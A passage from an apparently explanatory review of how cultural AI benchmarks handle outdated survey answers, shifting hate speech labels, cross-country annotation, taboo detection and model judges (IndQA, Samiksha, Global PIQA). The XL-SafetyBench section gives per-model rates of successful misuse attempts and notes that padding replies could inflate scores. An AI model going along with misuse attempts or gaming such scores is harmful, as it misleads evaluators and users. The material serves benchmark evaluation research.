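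A model can also fit recent opinion well without any knowledge of dates. Suppose support for a liberal position rose from 40% to 50% to 60% over three surveys, and a model always gives 65% because it leans liberal. It will match the newest survey best and look up to date. If support had fallen from 60% to 40%, the same model would match the oldest survey best. Models do tend to lean towards self-expression values, and many countries have been moving in that direction.

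Three of the four models in Daryani and colleagues' study placed countries further towards self-expression than the countries' latest surveys did. The models may be biased, which is the usual interpretation, or the countries may have kept moving in that direction since the surveys, most of which date from 2017 to 2020. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How an old survey penalises an up-to-date model

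Brazil shows how large this effect could be. Between 2006 and 2018, it moved in a fairly straight line on the map, at about 0.14 units per decade. If it has continued at that rate, it would be about 0.11 units from its last surveyed position by 2026. A model that placed Brazil perfectly in 2026 would then appear to be off by about 0.11, which is large compared with the four models' average errors of 0.15 to 0.24.

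The question about army rule shows the same thing for a single item. Nobody has published Bangladesh's 2026 answers, so suppose that opinion has gone about halfway back to where it was in 1996:

| | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad | Distance from 2018 | Distance from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2018 | 13.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% | 0 | 0.12 |
| Imagined opinion, 2026 | 7% | 16% | 23% | 54% | 0.12 | 0 |
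| Model that is right about 2026 | 7% | 16% | 23% | 54% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Model that repeats 2018 | 13.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% | 0 | 0.12 |

A benchmark that takes its gold answer from 2018 gives the outdated model a perfect alignment score of 1 and the correct model 0.88. With ChronoCulture's tolerance of 0.10, the correct model fails the item. Retraining a model on newer text would lower its score if it learned about the change.

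ChronoCulture's pairs can be used to estimate how many items outdated gold answers could affect. A model that reproduced the newer survey's answers perfectly would fail 21% of all pairs if it were graded against the older survey with a tolerance of 0.10. These are the pairs with strong and very strong shifts. If the gold answer were only the most common reply, the model would fail about 26%. Many of these pairs are decades apart, so an eight-year-old gold answer should cause fewer failures. But the failures would all be on the questions where attitudes changed most, and those are the questions where users are most likely to get outdated answers.

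A question that names the year, such as one about what Bangladeshis thought in 2018, has an answer that won't change. But it tests recent history, so a model's score on it is a poor measure of how well the model understands the country today. It may not even work as a history question, since naming a recent year barely changed what models predicted.

### When newer answers will arrive

According to Saha and colleagues, the World Values Survey had not released its eighth wave as of October 2026. Canada and Thailand were surveyed first, in early 2024. In a call for new investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) listed Bangladesh among the countries where interviews were under way or would start soon, while teams in Germany, Mexico and elsewhere were still raising money. Each country's investigators, who get the data before the public does, must raise their own funding, which helps explain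 why the surveys are so far apart.

The newest answers that benchmark makers can download are therefore from the seventh wave. According to the European Values Study, that wave's final update, in April 2024, added India's answers from 2023 and Uzbekistan's from 2022. Interviews for the study's own next round began in the first country in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026* outline.

The ISSP has similar delays. It asked about work in 2015 and again in 2025, but GESIS, the German institute that distributes the data, plans to publish the final release in August 2027 (*International Social Survey Programme*). Until then, a benchmark that needs final data has to use answers about work that are up to 12 years old.

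Extending the old trend is a poor substitute for a new survey. Approval of army rule in Bangladesh rose by 32 points in 22 years. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 51% in 2026, whereas the reversal imagined above gives 23%. Only ten of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied moved clearly in one direction. Four hardly moved, six reversed, and the other 20 followed paths that can't be classified from the data.

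### Whether the surveys measure real change

A difference between two surveys could come from a change in the question rather than the change in attitudes assumed so far. In Vietnam's 2001 survey, "having the army rule" was translated as "the role of the military", according to an article on the political science site Good Authority. Vietnamese people who answered "very good" may have been praising their army rather than endorsing military rule. If a later survey corrected the translation, approval would have dropped suddenly even if nobody had changed their mind.

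That is a failure of measurement invariance between two dates, and it would also cause ChronoCulture to count a model's correct prediction of no change as an underestimate. The question about army rule in Bangladesh is the same one that went wrong in Vietnam. The Bangladeshi figures may be sound, but the shift is so large that someone should check the wording in both years. Mistranslated political questions could also explain some of the models' poor results on politics.

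Vietnam is one of several cases. In *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, Rudnev (2016) checked nine translations of the question used in Muslim societies. Only those for Morocco and Malaysia were clearly about praying, while the others were about going to a mosque or were ambiguous. ChronoCulture leaves out questions about how often people do things, but translators can make the same kinds of mistakes with questions about attitudes.

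The speed of a change can help distinguish a real shift in attitudes from an effect of translation. Ronald Inglehart, who directed the World Values Survey, attributed new values to younger generations growing up in different conditions, as quoted by the Institute for Social Research in *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey*. Change of that kind takes decades, whereas a jump within five years may reflect a war, a coup or a new translation.

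Even when the translation is accurate, changing the list of options can change people's answers. One of the map's questions asks people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The 2001-era surveys offered ten qualities, and the latest offers 11, including "good manners". Suppose that everyone picks five. With ten qualities, each is chosen by 50% of people on average. If 60% choose good manners from the longer list, the other ten average 44%. Obedience could therefore lose six points without parents valuing it any less. Daryani and colleagues showed the models the same list as the respondents in each year, which makes the comparison fairer, but a six-point drop still wouldn't show that values had changed.

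Survey results can also differ because each survey samples different people. To measure how much difference chance alone produces, Saha and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples of 500 people from the same set of answers. The typical distance between the two samples was 0.016, and it exceeded about 0.034 only 5% of the time. Sampling chance is therefore too small to explain the strong shifts, but it could explain some of the smallest moderate ones.

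But that calculation covers only random error. Suppose a fifth of a country's people live in a border region where 70% support some policy, compared with 30% elsewhere. The national figure is 38%. If interviewers can't reach the region in one of the years, they will find 30%, and support will appear to shift by 0.08 even though nobody's opinion has changed. Weights can't fully correct this error, because nobody in the region was interviewed.

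ChronoCulture compares pairs of surveys and skips any in between, so it also misses changes that later reversed. If support for a policy rose from 40% to 60% and then fell back to 40%, the pair would count as stable. Daryani and colleagues found the reversals by including the intermediate surveys, but no benchmark built on these surveys has a gold answer for a year in which nobody asked the question. Someone testing a model's knowledge of such a year would have to interpolate or find another source.

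### Customs without a survey

Most benchmarks in the earlier sections have no dated record to check against. International surveys ask about religion, trust and government, but not about whether a guest should finish the food on the plate, what to give new parents or which group people associate with drug use. Saha and colleagues list everyday customs among the things ChronoCulture doesn't cover.

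The 21% figure can't be assumed to apply to those benchmarks, because customs may change more slowly than political opinions, or much faster when a government bans alcohol or a new payment app replaces envelopes of cash. Only asking people again can show whether the gold answers have changed, but survey trends can suggest which items to check first. If religion has become much less important to people in a country, that country's items about fasting and religious festivals are good candidates.

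## Hate speech datasets: words and targets that change

A hate speech dataset is a collection of online posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Developers use these datasets to train moderation software and to test whether language models recognise abuse. Unlike surveys, many of these datasets include no dates, so nobody can tell which labels are old enough to need checking.

### When a label changes and when only the posts change

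"Gammon" is a British word for cured ham that has also become an insult for angry, red-faced conservatives. Annotators would once have found the comment "Typical gammon" under a politician's speech puzzling but harmless, and would now label it an insult. This change in the correct label for the same text is an example of concept shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of label *y* given post *x*. A change in the mix of inputs is a change in P(x), how often each kind of post occurs. If people start to write more about politics and less about dinner, a dataset needs newer posts, but its old labels are still correct. After concept shift, someone has to relabel the old posts. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of benchmark developers, draws the same distinction.

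The new label also depends on the definition of hate speech. Many definitions cover only attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race or sexual orientation, so a political insult like "gammon" may count as abuse but not as hate speech.

Words like this are hard to moderate because they keep their old meanings. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) narrowed 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words to 19 that have both a harmless and an insulting sense, including "snowflake", "karen" and "curry". A filter can't catch the insult by blocking the word "snowflake" without also removing weather reports. The list is probably far from complete, because single runs of the two language models that helped select the words overlapped by only about 5%.

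Franzese and colleagues found that all 19 words moved from harmless to insulting, but this is weak evidence about language in general. They compared old newspapers, which rarely printed slurs, with recent posts mostly from extremist forums. They acknowledge that with these sources they could hardly have found a word that moved the other way.

Insults can also become signs of pride or friendship when the people they target reclaim them. The correct label then depends on the speaker. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities whether moderation software should report posts containing a slur against their own group. Participants answered twice for each post, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

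Google's Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, gives each post a single score based on its text. For posts with the n-word, the score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.14 on average if the author was an outsider, but by 0.42 if the author was Black. In effect, the tool treats the author as an outsider. No single gold answer can be right for both authors, so the item has to specify who is speaking, just as an item about etiquette has to describe the situation. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms that did this in one of its two tracks, where entrants could use the author's profile as well as the text. The posts were in English, Spanish and Italian, and *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), another entry, notes that people reclaim slurs differently in different languages.

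### Testing models on posts from different years

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether fixed datasets still work as language changes. It compares 20 models' results on two tests designed to reflect change with their scores on four fixed datasets that don't give dates for their posts. The models include GPT-4o, Perspective API and many small open models.

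In their first experiment, the models classified Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022. The measure was F1, which combines the share of real attacks that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average of 0.71 across both labels, but its F1 for attacks fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most other models declined too. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer insults.

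A change in the mix of posts explains most of GPT-4o's decline. One small model never flagged anything, so its F1 for harmless posts was 2*h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the share of posts that were harmless. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 therefore mean that attacks fell from about 50% of the posts to 29%. When attacks are rarer, a larger share of a model's flags are false alarms, and F1 falls even if the model is as good as before.

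GPT-4o's 2017 scores imply that it caught about 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless posts. With the same error rates and the 2022 mix of attacks and harmless posts, its F1 would have been about 0.63. Only the remaining drop, from 0.63 to 0.60, could come from changes in language or anything else that made the later posts harder to classify.

The comments are also an odd choice for studying English hate speech. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues collected from forums linked to Singapore for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (2023). About 81% are in Indonesian, and the models saw an English version, apparently a Google translation, which may have lost new slang. Only 9% of the attacks were on social groups, while 71% were on individuals. The same team of annotators labelled every year's comments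 under one set of guidelines, so the experiment can't show old labels becoming wrong.

The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that a new word, such as "doomscrolling", replaced a familiar one. The meaning stayed the same, so the model's answer should have too. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. The experiment included no swaps of one familiar word for another, so it isn't clear how many of these changes happened because the words were new.

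Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that a high rank on a fixed dataset doesn't predict a high rank on their tests. They report rank correlations (1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation) that are mostly negative. However, these figures don't match the scores in the same paper. Ranking the 20 models by their published F1 scores gives clearly positive correlations:

| Fixed dataset | Dated comments, as published | Dated comments, recalculated | New words, as published | New words, recalculated |
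|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

Fixed datasets therefore separate weak models from strong ones fairly well, even on newer material, but they are less reliable for choosing among the best. The top three models on HateCheck came 9th, 10th and 11th on the dated comments, while GPT-4o rose from fifth to first. Among HateCheck's top ten, the correlation between the two sets of results is −0.22. But the top three are versions of one model that its developers trained on Dynabench, and without them the correlation is 0.50. Training on material similar to the test may explain these reversals better than changes in language do.

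### Targets differ too

A hate speech dataset can have correct labels and still focus on the wrong groups. *HateDay* (2025) tested detection software on a representative sample of one day's Twitter posts. The software did much worse on these posts than on academic datasets, especially in non-European languages. One reason was that academic datasets emphasise different groups from the ones people attacked most often. Relabelling old posts wouldn't fix this mismatch, because it comes from which posts the datasets contain.

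*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared online hate in three of Singapore's languages over a single year. The targets differed most between languages, the way people described them as a threat differed less, and the moral language differed least. If this holds elsewhere, a dataset's makers could reuse some of its structure in another language but would need to identify the targets again. The wording also needs to be adapted locally. The Indonesian annotators for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asia, reported that some insults had no translation and that a word that seemed too formal in Jakarta was normal in Surabaya.

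### The same posts in five countries

People in different countries may label the same post differently, even when they all read it in the same language. To measure this, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Of these, 980 come from a mostly American dataset and 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of these four countries and five from the United States labelled every post, and the majority in each country decided that country's label.

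All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Singapore and South Africa differed most, on 26% of posts, and Australia and Britain least, on 16%. Lee and colleagues read the disputed posts and found that people mostly disagreed because they interpreted sarcasm differently or had personal views on divisive topics.

As with INDICA, some of this disagreement would arise by chance, because each panel has only five annotators. To account for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly formed random groups from the same annotators. Agreement between countries was on average 2.58 standard deviations lower than agreement between random groups. Nationality therefore does matter, but less than the 56.2% figure alone would suggest.

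Annotators can also label a post differently because they lack background knowledge. One post is a racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black part of New York. Annotators in four countries labelled it hateful, but those in South Africa didn't. It seems more likely that they didn't know who lives in Harlem than that they view racist jokes differently. Showing annotators a short explanation with the post would distinguish between the two possibilities.

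### One label or several

Dataset builders usually handle disagreement by combining all the votes into one label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined what this hides in HateXplain, whose annotators chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of the posts labelled offensive and 36% of those labelled normal. Some of that gap is expected, since "offensive" lies between the other two options. In 43% of the disputed test posts, annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they disagreed only about how bad the post was.

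The alternative is to keep a separate label for each group of annotators, as CREHate does, and report a model's score against each. Imagine two posts, each with 25 votes. The table shows how many annotators in each country called the post hateful:

| | Australia | Britain | Singapore | South Africa | US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 of 25 |
| Post B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 |

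A majority vote labels both posts harmless. Publishing the full split wouldn't distinguish them either, because 36% of annotators voted hateful on each. Only a breakdown by country shows that every Singaporean annotator considered post B hateful.

Suppose a test has 100 posts. All five countries agree on 80 of them, including 20 that they all consider hateful, and the other 20 are like post B. A model that always matches the majority label scores 100%. Against Singapore's labels it scores 80%, and it misses half of the 40 posts that Singaporeans consider hateful. A developer who saw only the combined score would think the model was ready for Singapore.

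### Whether group labels are stereotypes too

Critics can object that "the Singaporean view" is itself a stereotype, and there is some evidence for this. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), which also compares annotators from these five countries, found that Singaporeans agreed less often with one another than with Americans. One CREHate post, which complains that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude, was labelled "hate" for Australia and Britain but not for Singapore. Malays are about one in seven of Singapore's residents, so a random panel of five would include no Malays nearly half the time. Singapore's label may therefore not reflect the judgement of the people the post is about.

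Asking only the targeted group doesn't produce agreement either. In the study by Chance and colleagues, 21 annotators judged 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement averaged 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators had no training and often lacked context. Only one of the two who read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" recognised a reference to Beyoncé. Training and context might raise agreement, but the interviews suggest that personal history also leads members of the same community to different views.

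Group labels are still useful if dataset makers test them. They can publish the full split of votes within each group, and they can use random groups, as Lee and colleagues did, to check whether a grouping explains anything. If it doesn't, they should drop it. A developer can use a group score to learn that a model misses many posts that Singaporeans find hateful. The score can't predict what a particular Singaporean will think, and using it that way would be stereotyping. Merging all the votes still treats everyone as one group, and it gives the largest population the most influence.

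### Noticing a taboo that nobody asked about

Users can also cause offence without meaning to, and a model that recognises hateful posts may not warn them. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for such warnings in ten countries, using one local language for each. In a Turkish scenario, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The model gets credit if it points this out.

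For each country, a language model with web search generated candidate taboos, and two native speakers chose 20 of them. The chosen taboos cover gifts, food, death, public conduct, forms of address and local laws. Each taboo appears in five scenarios, so there are 100 scenarios per country. The score is the share of relevant replies that mention the taboo.

The ten leading models tested pointed out 49.9% of the taboos on average. They did best on the United States (69.5%) and worst on India (37.7%) and Türkiye (38.5%). The average rose to 83.2% when the user asked about the same behaviour directly, so the models could identify most of the taboos but often failed to mention them unless asked. Models developed for particular countries did worse, and most pointed out less than 15% of their own country's taboos.

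Choi and colleagues also measured how often each model gave in to attempts to misuse it, again with material written for each country. This table compares the two results for six of the models:

| Model | Taboos noticed | Misuse attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60% | 18% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 31% |
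| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | 92% |

Across all ten models, those that were harder to misuse also tended to detect more taboos (the correlation between successful misuse and taboos detected was −0.74). Among the seven whose developers keep the model files private, the correlation was only −0.27 and not statistically significant. Choi and colleagues conclude that the two abilities don't always go together and need separate scores. The −0.27 figure is weak evidence for this, because with only seven models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.61. The results for individual models are stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 detected far more taboos than Grok but was successfully misused more often, and a single safety score would hide this difference.

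The cultural score has no penalty for false alarms, because every scenario contains a taboo. A model that added a long list of possible offences to every reply would score very well but be tiresome to use. Adding scenarios without a taboo would fix this.

The taboos will also become outdated at different rates. Choi and colleagues searched separately for long-standing customs and for recent controversies and emerging norms. The recent ones are probably the most likely to change, along with the five items per country about local laws. Since each taboo appears in five scenarios, the repeal of a single law could lower an up-to-date model's score for that country by 5 points out of 100.

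## IndQA, Samiksha and Global PIQA: who writes and scores the questions

Most of the benchmarks described so far began with an existing test, a survey or a model's draft, which local people then checked or corrected. Three recent projects had people from the culture write the questions from the start, but each recruited a different kind of contributor. OpenAI recruited specialists for IndQA, a test of Indian culture. For Samiksha, Microsoft Research and two partners worked with Indian civil-society groups and ordinary speakers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, relied on language researchers around the world.

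| | IndQA | Samiksha | Global PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topics | OpenAI and its partners set ten domains, and experts choose what to ask | Civil-society groups suggest themes, and researchers combine them | Each team of contributors |
| Who writes the questions | 261 experts | Paid native speakers | More than 350 researchers |
| Who decides what a good answer is | The experts, through a rubric | Native speakers who rate each answer, with no gold answer | The contributors |
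| Who can object to a question | Other experts, during review | Language experts, before release | Other native speakers |

### Experts' questions and weighted rubrics

According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), the test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Its subjects include food, religion, sport, and law and ethics. The experts include a Malayalam poet, a chess grandmaster, a dictionary editor and a Telugu actor with more than 750 films.

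Each question comes with an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric that lists what a reply should include or avoid. The experts give each criterion points according to its importance. A language model then checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

An invented rubric for the question about taking wine to a colleague's home in India might look like this:

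| Criterion | Points | "No, Indians don't drink" | "It depends on the family, so ask first or bring sweets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that it depends on the household | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mentions that some states ban alcohol | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a safer gift | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Avoids claiming that all Indians abstain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The second reply gets 70%. With a single gold answer of "no", the first reply would have got full marks and the second none, so a rubric works better for questions whose answer depends on the situation. A rubric can also allow true details that the expert didn't list, whereas the judge that Madhusudan and colleagues used for INDICA marked replies down for such details.

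The weights are one person's judgement, even after review. If the expert had given the criterion about state law 8 points instead of 3, the second reply would have earned 7 out of 15, or 47%. A long reply that mentions every possible consideration also tends to earn points, unless the rubric penalises padding.

### How filtering affects the scores

OpenAI tried every IndQA question on its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of these models failed. This leaves room for scores to improve. Because of this filtering, though, a score of 35% doesn't show that a model can correctly answer about a third of questions on what matters in India.

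Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer keeps only the 500 questions that A failed, A will score 0% and B about 50%. The distortion in IndQA should be much smaller, because models share many weaknesses and several models had to fail a question for it to be kept.

OpenAI warns that the filter could put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. It also rules out using IndQA to rank languages, because each language has different questions. It plans to track progress within a family of models instead, but the filter affects some of those comparisons too. GPT-4o helped select the questions and OpenAI models released after the test did not, so part of any improvement the later models show over GPT-4o will come from the selection.

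The exam-preparation site Adda247 lists these scores from the launch:

| Model | IndQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking High) | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% |
| o3 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% |

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the table shows only how models performed in late 2025. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to mean much, especially given the filter. The improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o is more convincing, because GPT-4o scored higher even though the filter put it at a disadvantage.

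### Questions from people who might ask them

An expert can write a hard question about temple architecture, but may not know what a young mother in Kerala would type into a chatbot. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, tried to find out. Their partners were Karya, which offers digital work to Indians on low incomes, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI. The study covered health and took three months:

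1. The researchers interviewed five civil-society groups, four of which already ran chatbots. They had hoped for questions with marking criteria, but the groups mostly gave broader advice. The researchers turned it into eight topics and four criteria.
2. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 questions. They also adapted 780 from English chatbot logs, though many of these lacked context outside the original conversation.
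3. Three models answered about half of the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also chose the better of two answers and recorded their reasons aloud.

One writer asked if it was true, as they had heard, that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. A medical exam is unlikely to include either question, and a good answer to the second has to deal with the family as well as the medicine.

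The researchers still had a lot of influence. Their sample question about snake bites led several writers to ask about rat bites. They also had to choose between conflicting advice. One group accepted a reassuring but slightly misleading answer, while another wanted complete answers with references. Several groups pointed out that they couldn't speak for users, so consulting them is a poor substitute for asking users directly.

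### Researchers writing in their own languages

Global PIQA takes its format from PIQA, an English test of how physical objects behave. The revised version covers 141 language varieties. Contributors wrote at least 100 items for their language, each with a prompt and two solutions, under these rules:

- The correct solution should depend on the physical properties of objects.
- An average native speaker should be likely to know it.
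- The two solutions should be as similar as possible, but only one can be right.
- The items can't be translations from PIQA.

An invented example is the question of how to stop idli batter from turning sour too quickly, with the options "keep it somewhere cool" and "keep it somewhere warm". Many contributors submitted questions about other kinds of common sense, so the organisers relaxed the first rule.

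Of 146 teams, 128 drafted their items without a language model. Two teams that started from a model's drafts reported keeping only 15% and 22% of those drafts. Native speakers checked every item, and 98% of items were checked more than once. A final review still led to changes in 7% of items, which is a good reason to check items repeatedly even when experts write in their own language.

Outsiders also helped select and classify the items. The organisers used English translations to remove items that seemed trivially easy and to decide which items were culturally specific. They classed 60% of the final set as culturally specific.

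The locally written set has 100 items for each of 136 language varieties. To allow direct comparisons, the organisers added 103 questions with little cultural content and translated them into 131 varieties. Some leading commercial models average over 90% on both sets. On the translated set, the best open model tested, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88% for European languages but only 61% for sub-Saharan African languages.

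Scores above 90% on Global PIQA are consistent with 35% on IndQA because Global PIQA tests knowledge that most native speakers have, while IndQA keeps only questions that most of OpenAI's models failed to answer correctly.

*Global PIQA* also compares translated and local questions within a language. In Lingala, the best model scored 92% on translated questions and 72% on local ones, a gap the paper attributes to weaker cultural knowledge. The translated questions have four options and the local ones only two, so guessing helps more on the local set. A standard correction subtracts the score expected from guessing, then divides by the difference between 100% and that expected score. For Lingala's local questions, this gives (72 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 44%.

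| Language | Translated | Local | Translated, corrected | Local, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |

The correction widens the gap for Lingala from 20 points to 45. But in Isoko and Urhobo, two Nigerian languages, models did much better on the local items than on the translated ones. Models are unlikely to know local customs better than basic facts about objects, so the local items are probably easier or the translated ones harder to understand. Part of the Lingala gap could likewise come from local items that are harder or translated ones that are easier to understand. Each local score also has a margin of error of up to about 10 points because it comes from only 100 items.

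### When a language model judges the answers

Software can check a multiple-choice answer, but someone has to read an open-ended one. To save time, many researchers use a model judge, a language model that scores the answer using the question and the scoring instructions.

In the health study, the two AI judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, gave nearly every answer high marks. Their marks had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings. Even a perfect judge wouldn't reach 1, because human raters disagree with each other. But if two raters' marks correlated at only 0.3, a judge that knew each answer's true quality would reach √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with either of them, so 0.13 is very low. On average, the judges and the raters ranked the three models in broadly the same order.

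*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, extended the project to 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance, in 11 languages. The team consulted 14 civil-society groups, and native speakers made about 150,000 assessments. Across the 14 models that people rated, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between people's rankings and those of model judges was 0.27, so they agreed on which of two models was better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only 14 models, unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in five.

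People and judges differed most about GPT-5:

| How the answers were judged | GPT-5's rank |
|---|---|
| Model judges, one answer at a time | First |
| Model judges, two answers side by side | First |
| People, one answer at a time | Last |
| People, two answers side by side | Second |

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and emphasise that GPT-5 came last. But people preferred GPT-5 to most other models when they compared answers directly, so it's hard to conclude that they found it the worst.

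The rating form probably explains part of the difference. For content and language, an answer got 3 points if the rater ticked no faults, 2 for one fault and 1 for two or more. GPT-5's answers were often long and full of jargon, so they could lose points and still be more useful than a rival's. But GPT-5 also came last for trust, which this scoring doesn't explain. The models' overall averages were close, though, ranging from 2.43 to 2.68.

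The model judges were least reliable on culture. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge without local information can't be expected to assess cultural relevance meaningfully. The judges still gave an average score of 2.72 out of 3 for cultural relevance, and almost full marks to GPT-5. Human ratings varied more between models on local and cultural knowledge than on any other criterion. The judges agreed with one another on 92% of side-by-side comparisons, but this is poor evidence that they were right, because they may make the same mistakes.

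Showing a judge some examples of human ratings helped. Sarvam-M's rank correlation rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. The examples came from the same pool of human ratings used to test the judge, so a test against new ratings would be more convincing.

IndQA's judge has an easier task than Samiksha's because the rubric states what a good answer contains. The difference is like that between judging a NormAd story with the local rule and without it. Samiksha's low agreement may therefore not apply to IndQA, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often its grader agrees with the experts. Having the experts grade a few hundred replies with their own rubrics would show how often they agree with the grader.

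### Choosing an answer and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests how much multiple-choice options help models. The team used community sources to write 296 questions, in English and Igbo, about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that splits into exactly five parts. The wrong options include Western customs, customs of other ethnic groups and generalisations about Africa. Native speakers reviewed every question, and the team changed or removed any they couldn't agree on.

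The study's criticism of BLEnD shows why it matters who chooses the topics. BLEnD includes questions about what people in Northern Nigeria eat at Thanksgiving and do at Halloween, although Uzor and colleagues report that communities there celebrate neither.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, Llama 3.3 70B answered 99% correctly in English but only 46% when everything was in Igbo. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model developed for African languages, fell from 99.5% to 74%. The models then answered 59 of the questions in their own words, and native speakers marked the replies. Even in English, most models showed serious gaps in cultural knowledge. Switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse and their replies less suited to the situation.

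Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions let models match patterns without understanding. Scores of 99% suggest that the right option was easy to spot in English. But explaining a custom is harder than recognising it, for people as well as models, so the lower marks don't prove that the models had guessed. A simple check would be to show a model the options without the question. If it still usually chose the right one, the options alone would be revealing the answer.

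Models' judgments matched people's on the language quality of the open answers, but not on their cultural accuracy. The Samiksha results showed the same pattern, even though the languages and questions were very different.

### Culture in ordinary tasks

All of these projects still decide in advance which questions to ask. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that culture also affects tests that seem unrelated to it, by influencing which tasks researchers consider worth testing, what they count as a good answer, and the language and situation in which a model must respond.

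A Korean email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which a grader used to English business emails might mark as padding. Korean speech forms also depend on social rank, so a cheerful "Good question!" can be grammatically correct and still sound awkward. A model could answer every question about Korean holidays correctly and still leave out the opening remark and sound awkward.

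Samiksha supplies evidence for this argument from questions that did not ask about culture. When asked in Bengali about paying electricity bills or taking leave from work, some models answered with Bangladeshi payment apps and labour law, although the questions came from India. The models could infer the country only from the language, and Bengali is spoken in both countries. A fair test would state the user's location or give credit to a model that asks for it. In Gujarati, a reply about choosing a job translated "work–life balance" and "stepping stone" literally, which sounded unnatural.

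People from different cultures can also use rating scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. Two equally satisfied users might therefore give 3 and 4 out of 5, which is a failure of measurement invariance. Side-by-side choices reduce the problem because raters don't have to decide what a 4 means.

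Examining every choice for cultural assumptions would be too much for any team, so it's more practical to start with common tasks, such as writing emails, and have local people add criteria for tone. Those criteria would need the same checks as any other gold answer, since email manners differ between companies and generations.

### Pay, representation and secrecy

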